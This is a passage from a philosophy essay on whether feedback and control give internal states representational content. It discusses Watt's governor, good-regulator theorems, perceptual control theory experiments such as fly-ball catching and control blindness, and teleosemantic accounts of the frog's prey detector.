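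Van Gelder also points out that correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he requires a user. Van Gelder also denies that the angle and the speed correlate properly, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing, and the valve responds to the arms in the meantime. Bechtel thinks the lag makes the representation briefly inaccurate but doesn't stop it from being one. If he is right, misrepresentation is an everyday event in the governor. For example, when someone disconnects a loom, the engine speeds up while the arms still hang at the angle for the old speed.

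Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and that "representation" is too simple a notion for such a relationship. Bechtel replies that a thing can stand in for something and also help to change it, which seems right. When a driver sees the speedometer at 80 and eases off the pedal, the needle and the car's speed affect each other, and the needle still shows the speed.

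Bechtel's reply is less successful at showing that the angle represents *speed*. Weinberger points out that the order of causes depends on the time scale. Over a second or two, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms. Over several minutes, the load determines how much steam the engine needs and therefore the angle at which the arms must settle, and that angle determines the speed. He also thinks the governor's most important job is to match the supply of steam to the load. When the angle controls the valve for that purpose, it could just as well be serving as a sign that the load is light.

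One could try to separate speed from load by letting the boiler pressure fall while the load stays the same. The engine slows and the arms drop, so the angle of the arms follows the speed and not the load. But if the belt between the engine and the spindle slipped, the same reasoning would show that the angle follows the spindle's speed and not the engine's. The lamp raised the same problem for the thermostat. Bechtel can appeal to what Watt designed the arms to do, but then a designer's purpose determines what the angle represents, as it did for the thermostat.

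### What Conant and Ashby proved

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true, van Gelder would have been wrong about the governor, or at least about what follows from it.

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. In their proof, a good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Thobani explains the proof in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. If a good regulator might respond to the same state of the system in several ways, all those responses must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep one response for each state and discard the rest without making the regulator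 worse. The regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

For example, an engine's load may be light or heavy, and its valve has three positions. The two narrower positions both give the right speed under the light load, but only the widest does under the heavy load. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the two narrower positions under the light load, and picks the widest under the heavy one, always gets the right speed. But its valve position is not a function of the load. Conant and Ashby proved that if there is a good regulator, there is also a good one that doesn't choose at random. They regard the random one as unnecessarily complex. Thobani replies that a regulator without randomness might be harder to build.

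The theorem differs from its title in other ways too. The outcome of an engine that always stalls has zero entropy, so by this standard whatever makes it stall is a good regulator. Being a function is also a weak requirement, because a function can give the same value every time. In Thobani's example, the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and its angle is a function of where the hole is, but it doesn't model the hole in any interesting sense.

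The theorem also has limited bearing on whether feedback gives states their content, because it involves no feedback and no passage of time. The regulator responds to the system's state, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the regulator.

### The internal model principle

Control theorists put both time and feedback into a family of later results, known since the 1970s as the internal model principle. These results concern a source of disturbances, a thing that someone wants to control and a controller. Thobani examines a general version by W. M. Wonham, which makes four assumptions:

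- The states of the controller and of the thing it controls depend only on the state of the source of disturbances.
- The sequence of the controller's states over time is enough to work out how the disturbances began.
- Control eventually becomes perfect.
- Once control is perfect, the controller runs by itself, because it receives only an error signal and the error is now zero.

The conclusion is that the controller's states match the states of the source of disturbances one to one and change in step with them. Unlike a fixed putter, such a controller must change when the disturbances vary.

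Cruise control in a car is a simple case. Watt's governor responds only to the present speed, but a cruise controller also adds up all its past errors, counting too slow as positive and too fast as negative. Suppose it supplies two units of engine force for every unit of this running total, plus an amount proportional to the present error. On a road that takes 50 units of force, the car can hold exactly the chosen speed only when the total is 25. On a hill that takes 80 units, the total must climb to 40. Nothing in the controller measures the hill, but the total ends up matching it and stays there after the error is gone. Weinberger notes that a controller of this kind, unlike Watt's governor, must keep track of its set-point.

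This is a more impressive result than Conant and Ashby's, and the feedback loop produces the match. But Thobani objects that the principle's notion of an internal model is too permissive, because it covers things that plainly have none. His first example is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually becomes level. The length of the spring matches the height of the ground one to one, and once the ground is level, neither changes. He shows that the spring meets all the principle's conditions. But the spring doesn't use its length to work out anything about the ground, and it cannot run "offline", since it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

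One could strengthen the principle by requiring the controller to be cut off from the disturbances once control is perfect. Thobani's second example meets that condition too. High and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Nothing touches the rock again. The rock's radioactive decay acts as a clock that is never in the same state twice. The rock's location and clock together determine how high the current wave is. Its states can therefore be divided into those that occur with high waves and those that occur with low waves, and these two groups match the waves perfectly. But one can tell which group a state belongs to only by looking at the waves or consulting an endless list.

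Thobani concludes that a model must make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at something. By that standard, the cruise controller is a better candidate for a model than the rock or the spring. Its running total sets the engine's force, and if someone cut the error signal, the force would stay right for as long as the slope stayed the same. It is debatable whether that counts as a prediction that the slope will continue.

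### A theorem about every good regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it means to have a model and so prove a result that does cover every good regulator. On their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can assign its internal states beliefs that change as a careful reasoner's would.

The agent is a machine with a set X of internal states. A function r gives the action it takes in each state, and a function u gives its next state, based on its present state and its sensor reading. The environment has its own set Y of states. A function e takes the environment's present state and the agent's action, and gives the environment's next state and a sensor reading. In each time step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent's state changes in response. So the pair (x, y) becomes

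(u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

The *good set* G contains all the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as success. Using pairs allows the theorem to cover both a thermostat, which regulates a room, and an animal, which regulates its own body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty *regulating set* R that is forward-closed, which means that every pair in R leads to a pair in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever.

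The observer then reads a belief off each state of the agent:

ψ(x) = all the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). These beliefs must change consistently. If the agent considers an environment state possible, and its action would lead from there to a new state that fits the sensor reading, it must consider that new state possible next. The agent may forget some of what it could have worked out, but it may not rule out a state without grounds.

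The observer uses the good set G to attribute goals to the agent in the same way. In state x, the agent wants the environment to be in one of the states that G pairs with x. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with a given G and R, if and only if its beliefs change consistently, its belief in at least one state is true of some environment state, and in every state it believes that its goal is met.

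The proof takes only a few lines because each condition on R translates directly into a condition on beliefs. If every pair in R leads to another pair in R, then an environment state that the agent considers possible always leads to one that it considers possible next, which is what consistency requires. R contains a pair exactly when some state has a belief that can be satisfied. And R lies inside G exactly when believing what R assigns guarantees getting what G assigns. (The theorem is for systems that move in discrete steps without any element of chance, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to chance is not straightforward.)

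### A governor with two states

A very small governor shows how this works. Its engine has six speeds, from 0 to 5, and it permanently stalls at 0 and permanently breaks at 5. The governor has two states, "open" and "closed", for the position of its valve. The engine gains one unit of speed per step when the valve is open and loses one when it is closed. A sensor then sends a current if the new speed is 3 or more. The governor closes the valve if there is a current and opens it otherwise. The good set contains every pair with a speed from 1 to 4.

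| Valve | Speed | Next speed | Current? | Next valve position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 2 | No | Open |
| Open | 2 | 3 | Yes | Closed |
| Open | 3 | 4 | Yes | Closed |
| Open | 4 | 5 (breaks) | Yes | Closed |
| Closed | 1 | 0 (stalls) | No | Open |
| Closed | 2 | 1 | No | Open |
| Closed | 3 | 2 | No | Open |
| Closed | 4 | 3 | Yes | Closed |

Two of these eight pairs lead immediately to disaster. Each of the other six leads to another of the six, so together they form a regulating set. This set determines the governor's beliefs. When the valve is open, the governor believes that the speed is 1, 2 or 3, and when the valve is closed, it believes that the speed is 2, 3 or 4.

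These beliefs change as they should. While the valve is open, the governor's belief is that the next speed will be 2, 3 or 4. If the sensor then sends a current, only 3 and 4 remain possible. The valve closes, and the new belief is "2, 3 or 4", which is vaguer than the evidence allows but includes every speed that is still possible.

The same governor, unchanged inside, can be connected to a cold store. An open valve lets in coolant, which lowers the temperature by one degree per step, and when the valve is closed the temperature rises by one degree per step. The sensor sends a current if the new temperature is 2 degrees or less. At 0 degrees the food freezes, and at 5 it spoils. This is the engine with each speed *n* relabelled as a temperature of 5 − *n*, so every row of the table still holds.

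| Valve | Belief about the engine | Belief about the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The speed is 1, 2 or 3 | The temperature is 2, 3 or 4 |
| Closed | The speed is 2, 3 or 4 | The temperature is 1, 2 or 3 |

The open state leans towards "slow" in the first case and towards "warm" in the second. The theorem does not require the environment in the model to be the real one. If the governor *could* regulate the cold store, an observer may interpret it as believing things about a cold store while it is running an engine. So under the theorem, being attached to only one of them at a time does not decide which one the governor's states are about. More complicated governors would fit fewer environments, as Dennett argued for the thermostat, but relabelling always produces another that fits.

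### What the observer chooses

Virgo and colleagues accept this. They treat a model as part of a stance an observer takes towards a system, much like Dennett's intentional stance, although the patterns that make the stance possible are real. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) had already redescribed Watt's governor in a similar spirit, using active inference, a theory that explains perception and action by an agent's predictions about what it will sense.

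The observer has to decide which part of the world is the agent. With small changes to the definitions, the observer could treat the engine as the agent and the valve as its environment, and would then attribute to an engine at speed 1 the belief that the valve is open. The observer must also decide what counts as success. If only speed 3 is good, the little governor has no regulating set and so is not a regulator. Virgo and colleagues mention biological reasons for preferring some goals to others. An organism's good set, for example, might contain all the states in which it still exists.

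Even when the agent and the goal are fixed, there can be several regulating sets. An engine at speed 2 with the valve open goes to speed 3 with the valve closed, then straight back. These two pairs of speed and valve position also form a regulating set. On this reading, an open valve means that the speed is exactly 2. If the engine starts at speed 1 with the valve open, the governor's belief is false on this reading but true on the earlier one, though the governor and the engine are the same in both cases.

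The choice of regulating set also affects what counts as a mistake. While a system stays inside its regulating set, all the beliefs that the observer reads off that set are true by definition, so the governor can be wrong only if it starts outside the set or something knocks it out. With the largest regulating set, a false belief always means the system will fail. If someone jolts the engine to speed 4 while the valve is open, the governor falsely believes that the speed is 1, 2 or 3, and the engine breaks. With the two-pair set, the false belief at speed 1 does no harm. This is a reason to prefer the largest set, since misrepresentation is supposed to explain failure. But it explains rather little here, because the belief's content was defined by what leads to success.

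The theorem also doesn't guarantee an interesting model. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has only one state and "achieves its goal" by existing. It meets the definition of a good regulator, so it has a belief that never changes, which is that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A fixed golf putter is like the doorstop. Thobani would say that it has no model, whereas Virgo and colleagues say that it has a trivial one.

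But Thobani's rock shows that beliefs that change are not enough to make a model interesting. If the good set contains every possible pair, so that nothing counts as failure, then the pairs of rock state and wave height that actually occur form a regulating set. An observer who uses this set will interpret the rock as being certain, at every moment, of the current wave's height. Yet the rock senses nothing after the first wave and never affects the waves. So a system can satisfy the theorem without being in a feedback loop with the world.

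Virgo and colleagues think the detective differs from the doorstop in being "intertwined" with the environment, solving the case through complex feedback that runs through both. If that is right, feedback may be what makes an interpretation worth taking seriously, even though an interpretation is available without it. They have not yet defined how intertwined a system must be. Another way to limit the observer's freedom of interpretation is to require the same agent to achieve many different goals, as some game-playing agents do.

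## A person holding a shape steady: finding the variable under control

In the theorem about regulators, an observer chooses what counts as success for the governor. With a living system, an experimenter can instead try to find out what counts as success for it. Suppose a woman sits at a screen on which a rectangle keeps getting taller and shorter. She can make it wider or narrower by moving a mouse, and she has been told to keep its size the same. The rectangle's shape keeps changing, but her movements keep something about it nearly constant. This could be the area or the perimeter, and she may not know which.

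Tasks like this come from perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers and his colleagues developed from the 1950s onwards. According to the theory, people and animals act to keep their perceptions at certain values, using a loop much like a thermostat's. A signal in the nervous system varies with some feature of the surroundings, the brain compares it with a set-point (Powers's term is "reference signal"), and the difference drives the muscles. In *DEMO1*, a guide for teachers, Powers (1990) points out that no single action always produces the required result in a changeable world. A driver who wants to stay in her lane must steer one way in a gust from the left and the other way in a gust from the right. An observer can learn more about what she is doing from what her movements keep constant than from the movements themselves.

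### The test for the controlled variable

Researchers in this tradition use a procedure adapted from control engineering:

1. Propose a variable that the person might be controlling, and define it precisely enough to calculate.
2. Choose a disturbance, and predict how far it would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual movement with the prediction.
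4. Reject the variable if it moves about as freely as predicted.
5. If it hardly moves, check that the person can sense it and that her actions are what hold it still. Control should fail when something blocks her view or stops her from acting.
6. Repeat with other disturbances and better definitions.

In *You Say You Had a Revolution*, the psychologist Richard Marken (2009) describes a beaver building a dam. Perhaps the beaver is controlling the noise of running water and wants silence. To test this, an experimenter could play the sound of water through a loudspeaker near the dam. If the noise reaching the beaver goes up and stays up, the beaver isn't controlling it. If the beaver piles mud and sticks around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the proposal passes the test. Nobody had tried this systematically when Marken wrote, though observations of beavers suggested it might work.

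This experiment looks for a variable that stays steady when it should have changed, whereas most experiments in psychology look for something that changes behaviour. Switching the lamp beside the thermostat on and off was a test of this kind, and it showed that the room's temperature was not the variable under control, because it changed.

Passing the test does not show that a system contains a set-point. The speed of a steam engine with Watt's governor would pass, though the governor has no set-point. Powers's theory also claims that people's brains contain set-points, and that claim needs separate evidence.

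### Area or perimeter

Marken's website, MindReadings, has a version of the rectangle task that anyone can try. For one minute, the player keeps a rectangle the same size as a circle in the corner of the screen while the program varies the rectangle's height. In a simpler example without the circle, the rectangle starts at 10 by 10, with an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40, and the program then stretches its height to 15.

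| What the player does | Width | Area | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 150 | 50 |
| Keeps the area constant | 6.67 | 100 | 43.3 |
| Keeps the perimeter constant | 5 | 75 | 40 |

With perfect control, one disturbance would be enough to tell the two apart. Real players are never perfect, so the program scores each candidate over the whole minute with a measure of stability,

S = 1 − V_obs / V_exp,

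where V_obs is the variance that the candidate actually showed and V_exp is the variance it would have shown without control. A variable that somebody controls well scores close to 1, and one that moves freely scores close to 0.

A variable can score high even if the player is controlling a different one. Suppose the height spends equal time at 5, 10 and 15, and the player keeps the area perfectly constant. The area then scores 1, but the perimeter still scores 0.74, because a player who narrows a tall rectangle to preserve its area also undoes most of the change in its perimeter. If the player controls the perimeter instead, the area scores 0.92. Smaller disturbances make the two harder to tell apart. If the height only varies between 9, 10 and 11, a player who controls the area gives the perimeter a score of 0.996, and a slightly unsteady hand would hide the difference. MindReadings gives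 the same warning about variables that change together, and offers a graph as a second clue. A plot of width against height is a curve if the player controls the area and a straight line if the player controls the perimeter.

The test can only compare candidates that someone has thought of. If a player's sense of size gives width twice the weight of height, she will keep the height plus twice the width constant. With heights of 5, 10 and 15, the area then scores 0.73 and the perimeter 0.75. A researcher who tried only those two would slightly favour the perimeter and be wrong. The low scores suggest that a better candidate exists, but a clumsy player who was controlling the perimeter could also produce them. Some candidates, such as the diagonal, are easier to rule out. The diagonal starts at 14.1, and once the height reaches 15 no width can bring it back to that value, so no player could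 be holding it steady.

Other candidates score equally well because nothing in the experiment distinguishes them. In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken describes a task with a target disk and a second disk for context. As long as the second disk stays the same, players appear to be controlling the size of the target. Varying the second disk shows that they are controlling the relation between the two disks.

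The distality problem also arises here. A player who matches the rectangle to the circle might be comparing their areas on the screen or the areas of their images on her retina. Because the two shapes are equally far away, their areas on the screen match exactly when their retinal areas do, even if she moves her chair. An experimenter could tell which she compares by moving the circle to a second screen twice as far away, where its retinal image would cover a quarter of the area. If she compared retinal areas, she would shrink the rectangle to a quarter of its area, and if she compared areas on the screens, she would leave it alone. But no experiment on her behaviour could distinguish control of the area from control of its square root, since neither can change without the other.

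### When correlation fails

In a well-controlled task, the variable that correlates most strongly with a person's movements can be the wrong one. Powers asked people to keep a cursor on a target by moving a handle while an invisible disturbance pushed the cursor to and fro. According to Marken, the handle's correlation with the cursor was close to zero, and its correlation with the disturbance was about −0.99. Yet the participants couldn't see the disturbance and had only the cursor to guide their movements.

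The cursor's distance from the target is the sum of the disturbance and the handle's effect. If the disturbance pushes the cursor 8 cm to the right, a skilled participant holds the handle where it pushes the cursor 8 cm to the left. If the disturbance then changes to 6 cm left, the participant moves the handle to push the cursor 6 cm right. The handle therefore mirrors the disturbance, and the cursor hardly leaves the target. The small movements that remain depend on how fast the disturbance is changing, the participant's delays and tremor, all of which have little to do with the handle's position.

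Marken repeated the experiment with the same disturbance on two trials. The participant's handle movements were nearly identical both times, but the cursor's movements did not match. He calls it paradoxical that the cursor, the only possible cause of the behaviour, appears not to cause it. The paradox disappears if, as he accepts, the cursor and the handle affect each other at the same time. The cursor guides the hand, but the hand removes nearly all of the cursor's variation, so little is left to correlate with the hand's movements.

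This is awkward for any account of content based on covariation. Someone who recorded the brain state that drives the hand, and asked what it covaries with, would find the invisible disturbance and miss the cursor. (Measures of how much information a neuron's firing carries can mislead in the same way if the animal is controlling the variable during the recording.)

A strong link between a disturbance and an action doesn't identify the controlled variable either. If someone puts a heater near a thermostat's sensor, the furnace produces less heat, as it would if the device controlled temperature. Marken argues that a device controlling humidity could show the same relationship. Warming the air lowers its relative humidity, so a furnace that kept humidity steady would also cut back. The strength of the link can also depend on the surroundings. When a pedestrian steps out, a cyclist squeezes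 the brakes with a different force on a wet road than on a dry one, and looks more responsive in the wet, though only the road has changed.

### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder sees a ball hit high into the air, runs, and is usually there when it comes down. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what fielders control as they run. One theory is that they use an unconscious model of how balls fly to work out the landing point, then go there. Another is that they run so that the ball's image seems to travel along a straight line. The physicist Seville Chapman proposed a third theory in 1968, now called optical acceleration cancellation, in which fielders watch how fast the ball climbs in their view and adjust their running to keep that speed constant.

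The third theory works because of some simple geometry. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball be in the air for T seconds. After t seconds its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the strength of gravity. If a fielder running at a steady speed is on course to meet the ball, the horizontal distance between them shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time T, so it equals V(T − t), where V is the speed at which the two approach each other. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance:

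tan(angle) = ½gt(T − t) / V(T − t) = (g / 2V) × t.

It grows in proportion to time unless the fielder is off course. The table below is for fielders who stand still while a ball approaches at 15 metres per second and stays up for four seconds (with g rounded to 10 m/s²).

| Time | Ball will land at the fielder's feet | 6 m behind the fielder | 6 m in front of the fielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
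| 2 s | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 3 s | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.71 |

In the third column the climb speeds up, so the fielder should run back. In the last column it slows down, so the fielder should run forward. The rule gets fielders to the ball without giving them its landing place or time.

McLeod and Dienes (1996) studied people catching real balls and found that they ran in a way that kept this acceleration close to zero. But a fielder who predicted the landing point and ran towards it at the right steady speed would also have kept it close to zero, as a side effect. Ordinary fly balls therefore can't show which theory is right, because the ball's path is fixed once it leaves the bat and only the fielder's running changes the view.

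Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, got round this by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so that some virtual balls followed paths no real ball could. Twelve college players, eight from baseball and four from softball, wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square. The recorded movements of each player's head and glove fitted optical acceleration cancellation better than either rival. Warren told Brown University (2010) that fielders need only track this one optical variable, without heavy computation to predict the landing point.

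Marken proposes a fourth candidate, the speed of the ball's image. In MindReadings' *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a simulated fielder that cancels the image's acceleration misses balls that a fielder controlling its speed catches. This happens because the first fielder can hold the acceleration near zero while the image climbs at the wrong speed. In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) had people chase toy helicopters, whose unpredictable paths affect the rival optical variables in different ways.

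In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) reopened the question of prediction with a new disturbance, a change in gravity. Using virtual reality, they made gravity normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker, and analysed the runs of eleven people over some 900 trials each. In their model, the fielder keeps re-estimating where and when the ball will land, and adjusts her running to match. She bases these estimates on the ball's apparent size and motion, and on her prior knowledge of the ball's actual size and the strength of gravity. If gravity is stronger than she assumes, she will think she has more time than she does.

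The gravity changes bent people's paths, and the predictive model reproduced the pattern when people were assumed to give Earth's normal gravity about a fifth of the weight and the simulated gravity the rest. A model that cancelled optical acceleration did not reproduce it, even with extra adjustable parameters. Aguado and López-Moliner found the two models almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, which Fink and colleagues had used, so the 2009 result does not count against the idea that fielders predict continuously. The newer result isn't final either, because the ball vanished for the last tenth of each flight and nobody caught it. People's judgements of *when* it would land also suggested considerably more reliance on Earth's gravity than their running did.

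Both theories describe a feedback loop, since the fielder's running changes what she sees, which changes how she runs next. They differ on how far from the fielder the controlled variable lies. Fielders who cancel optical acceleration hold steady a feature of the ball's image, whereas on Aguado and López-Moliner's account they try to reduce their estimated distance from a spot on the grass. Evidence for the first theory would favour the view that the state guiding the running represents something about the image, and evidence for the second would favour the view that it represents something farther away, the fielder's distance from that spot.

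### Control blindness

People are poor at working out what someone else is controlling just by watching them. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, with their pens in opposite loops of a rubber band knotted in the middle. The demonstrator, on the right, moved his pen about. The volunteer, on the left, followed an instruction to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board, and the viewers had to guess that instruction.

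| Viewers | Number | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a university open day | 102 | 0 |
| Online viewers, told that the band had a knot | 203 | 26 |
| Visitors told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 |
| Visitors told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 |

Many viewers saw the trail of ink and thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the volunteer had been told to copy the demonstrator or do the opposite. Telling people to watch the knot made no measurable difference, though they reported looking at it for longer. After reading the right answer, about two-thirds of the online viewers found it highly believable.

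"Do the opposite" is a better guess than the scoring suggests. The knot stays over the dot only if the volunteer's pen mirrors the demonstrator's, so the video fits both instructions. Willett and colleagues built a computer model whose only input was the position of the knot, and it accounted for 97% of the variance in the volunteer's pen movements. This shows that mirroring can be a side effect of controlling the knot. But a model built to mirror the demonstrator's pen would presumably have fitted well too. The experimenters could rule out deliberate mirroring because they knew the instruction.

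A further disturbance could have decided the matter without that knowledge. If the volunteer's half of the band were twice as stiff, keeping the knot in place would require the volunteer's pen to move only about half as far as the demonstrator's. Someone who was mirroring would still move equally far and drag the knot off the dot. The viewers could not try this, so their failure is partly due to the evidence they had. Their failure does not refute Dennett, who ties belief to the best interpretation of a system, not the first one that occurs to people. But the best interpretation would have to predict what happens with the stiffer band, and watching the original video is a bad way to find that interpretation.

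The model also fitted best when its target was a point slightly to one side of the dot. Its average error was then 3% of the pen's range of movement, compared with 7% when the target was the dot itself. Willett and colleagues attribute this to parallax. From where the volunteer stood, the knot looked as if it was over the dot when it was slightly to one side. They conclude that the volunteer was controlling the perceived distance between knot and dot rather than the actual distance.

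Because of parallax, that perception could have been about either of two things. If it was about how the knot and dot lined up from the volunteer's position, it was accurate. If it was about where the knot was on the board, it was slightly wrong throughout, and the error explains why the volunteer tried to follow the instruction but didn't quite succeed. The second reading is more natural for a person who has understood the instruction, but the test can't show which is correct, because the volunteer's pen would have moved the same way in either case.

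### Controlled variables and represented variables

Even a complete list of the variables someone controls would not specify the content of any particular state in her brain. A player could keep the rectangle's area constant without having any state that represents area. She might have one state for the height and another for the width, and know from practice that a height of 15 goes with a width of 6.67. She would score the same as a player who saw the area directly. To tell the two players apart, an experimenter would have to record or change states inside their brains.

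People also represent much that they are not controlling. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people do not use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether a ball is catchable. So even if that strategy correctly describes how fielders run, it does not cover everything they can tell about the ball. And if someone unplugs the mouse during the rectangle task, the stability of both area and perimeter falls to zero, but the player still sees the rectangle grow and shrink.

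A defender of feedback can say that she sees its size because she has handled things of different sizes before and found out whether she had judged them correctly. That may be true, but the test examines only the loop running now. For a few seconds during a famous catch in the 1954 World Series, a player had past experience but no current loop with the ball. Willie Mays of the New York Giants turned his back on a long fly ball, ran straight to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Luck may have helped him, as Brown University notes. But while he wasn't looking, he had no image of the ball to control, and he still ran to where it would come down.

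## The frog's prey signal: feedback through selection and learning

While Willie Mays had his back to the ball, the feedback that helped him came from earlier catches. Useful feedback can also date from before an animal's birth. When something small and dark moves past a frog, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The frog does this partly because its ancestors got food by doing the same.

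Different cells in the frog's retina respond to different places, and each leads to a strike in the matching direction. The firing of one such cell, R, could mean that there is a fly at a certain place, that there is food there, or only that something small and dark is moving there. Philosophers have argued about R for decades, partly because the mechanism is so simple. A theory of content that can't explain one detector and one response is unlikely to explain a whole brain.

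An experimenter could find out what triggers R by presenting the frog with dummies that differ in one feature at a time, such as a dark pellet and a pale one of the same size. But the results would not settle what R means. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet may be mistaking it for food, or it may be correctly registering that something small and dark has gone by.

### Selection as a slow loop

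The catch comes too late to affect the firing that led to it, but it helps the frog survive and reproduce. Over many generations, these effects explain why frogs have the detector. Most teleosemantic theories define functions by this history of selection. In Karen Neander's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and so led natural selection to favour the part. A damaged part keeps its function, so the function is a standard that the part can fail to meet, and no designer had to set it.

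But selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Neander gives the example of antelopes whose haemoglobin changes shape. The new shape takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes climb higher, where they find richer pasture, grow healthier and leave more young. Each of these effects helped the new shape spread, so each could count as its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, the tongue caught them, they nourished the frog, and the frog bred. Much of the dispute about R is over which link in this chain gives R its content.

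### Millikan, Neander and Dretske

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by how the animal uses it. On her account, a representation passes between a producer, here the frog's visual system, and a consumer, here the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. R's content is whatever R had to correspond to for the consumer to do this in the usual way, on the past occasions that kept such mechanisms in existence. R had to correspond to food where the tongue struck, so it means that there is frog food there. This also gives an answer to the distality problem, since R means the food and not the light reflected from it, which does not feed the frog.

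Critics reply that the frog needed other things too, such as oxygen, gravity and the absence of a crow about to eat it. Millikan's interpreters exclude oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not R occurs. The crow is harder to exclude. Millikan answers that R could mean "food with no crow nearby" only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that correspond to that whole condition. She argues that this would require the system to be sensitive to signs of the condition, and that there are no such signs at the frog's eye. This is plausible, but it brings the producer's abilities into a theory that seemed to rest on the consumer's needs.

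Neander starts from what the producer can detect. Natural selection favoured the frog's visual system for firing in response to small, dark, moving things, because such things were often food. It can't have favoured the system for responding to nourishment, because the system can't do that. On her theory, R therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present. The light on the retina also causes R, but the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object and not the other way round, so the content is the object. She holds that such content suits the science of vision, which explains how an animal detects visible features before it detects any deeper ones.

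On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Misrepresentation is still possible, because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own legs. But on this view misrepresentation is much rarer than most people would expect, and it doesn't explain why a healthy frog that catches pellets goes hungry.

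Fred Dretske, whose account of the thermostat combined indication with function, saw a problem for simple detectors like the frog's. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Adding a second detector, say for light, would not settle which function is the right one, since the state could then mean "magnetic north or dim light".

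Dretske's remedy in 1986 was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs can serve as a rival content. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, but he still held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour. For example, an animal that has learned to reach left for a peanut does so because of what an internal state indicated while it was learning. An inborn signal like R has no such history within the frog's life, so Dretske thought that what it indicates is irrelevant to the movement it produces. Shea thinks this is a mistake, since selection also connects signals to movements because of what the signals correlate with.

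### Shea's account

Shea's own theory has two parts, one about what a system has the function of doing and one about how its internal states help it do that.

He calls the relevant functions task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly and there is a suitable explanation of why it does so. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to several kinds of input and in a range of conditions that could have prevented it. Small differences along a single scale don't count as different kinds of input. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes does not qualify, though one that also responds to light just qualifies. An ordinary thermostat also seems to fail, because it responds only to temperature.

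The suitable explanation is usually that one of three kinds of feedback has stabilised the outcome:

- **Natural selection:** producing the outcome helped the system's ancestors to reproduce.
- **Learning:** producing it in the past led to feedback that strengthened the disposition to produce it.
- **Persistence:** producing it has helped to keep this particular organism alive.

Shea lists these three because it would cover too much to define a thing's function as any effect that explains why the thing is there. A leaking gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the hose's function. Deliberate design can also give a thing a task function, but Shea sets design aside when explaining where content first comes from.

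A small robot shows what the history adds. It moves along a track and has one internal state, r, that varies with its position and another, t, that fixes where it stops. A comparator subtracts r from t, and the difference drives the wheels. Suppose t is set to 60 cm, where there is a charger. If the robot is pushed to 20 cm, the difference of 40 sends it back. If a knock then changes t to 75, the robot heads for 75 cm just as reliably. It may have failed to reach its goal or reached a new one, and the present loop doesn't determine which. But if the robot is still running because it has recharged at 60 cm, there is a reason to call the change a failure. Shea treats the robot as if it were an organism here. A thermostat with a bent strip raised the same difficulty. The robot's slower loop, in which recharging at 60 cm keeps it running, partly solves it.

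The other part of the theory is correlation. A state F carries exploitable information about a condition G if, within some region, the probability of G given F is consistently higher (or consistently lower) than the probability of G in general, and for the same reason throughout. Shea gives an example where the reasons differ: a shade of green is a sign of a harmful bacterium in meat and happens to be a sign of a plant toxin in leaves. Someone who got ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right about the leaves only by luck.

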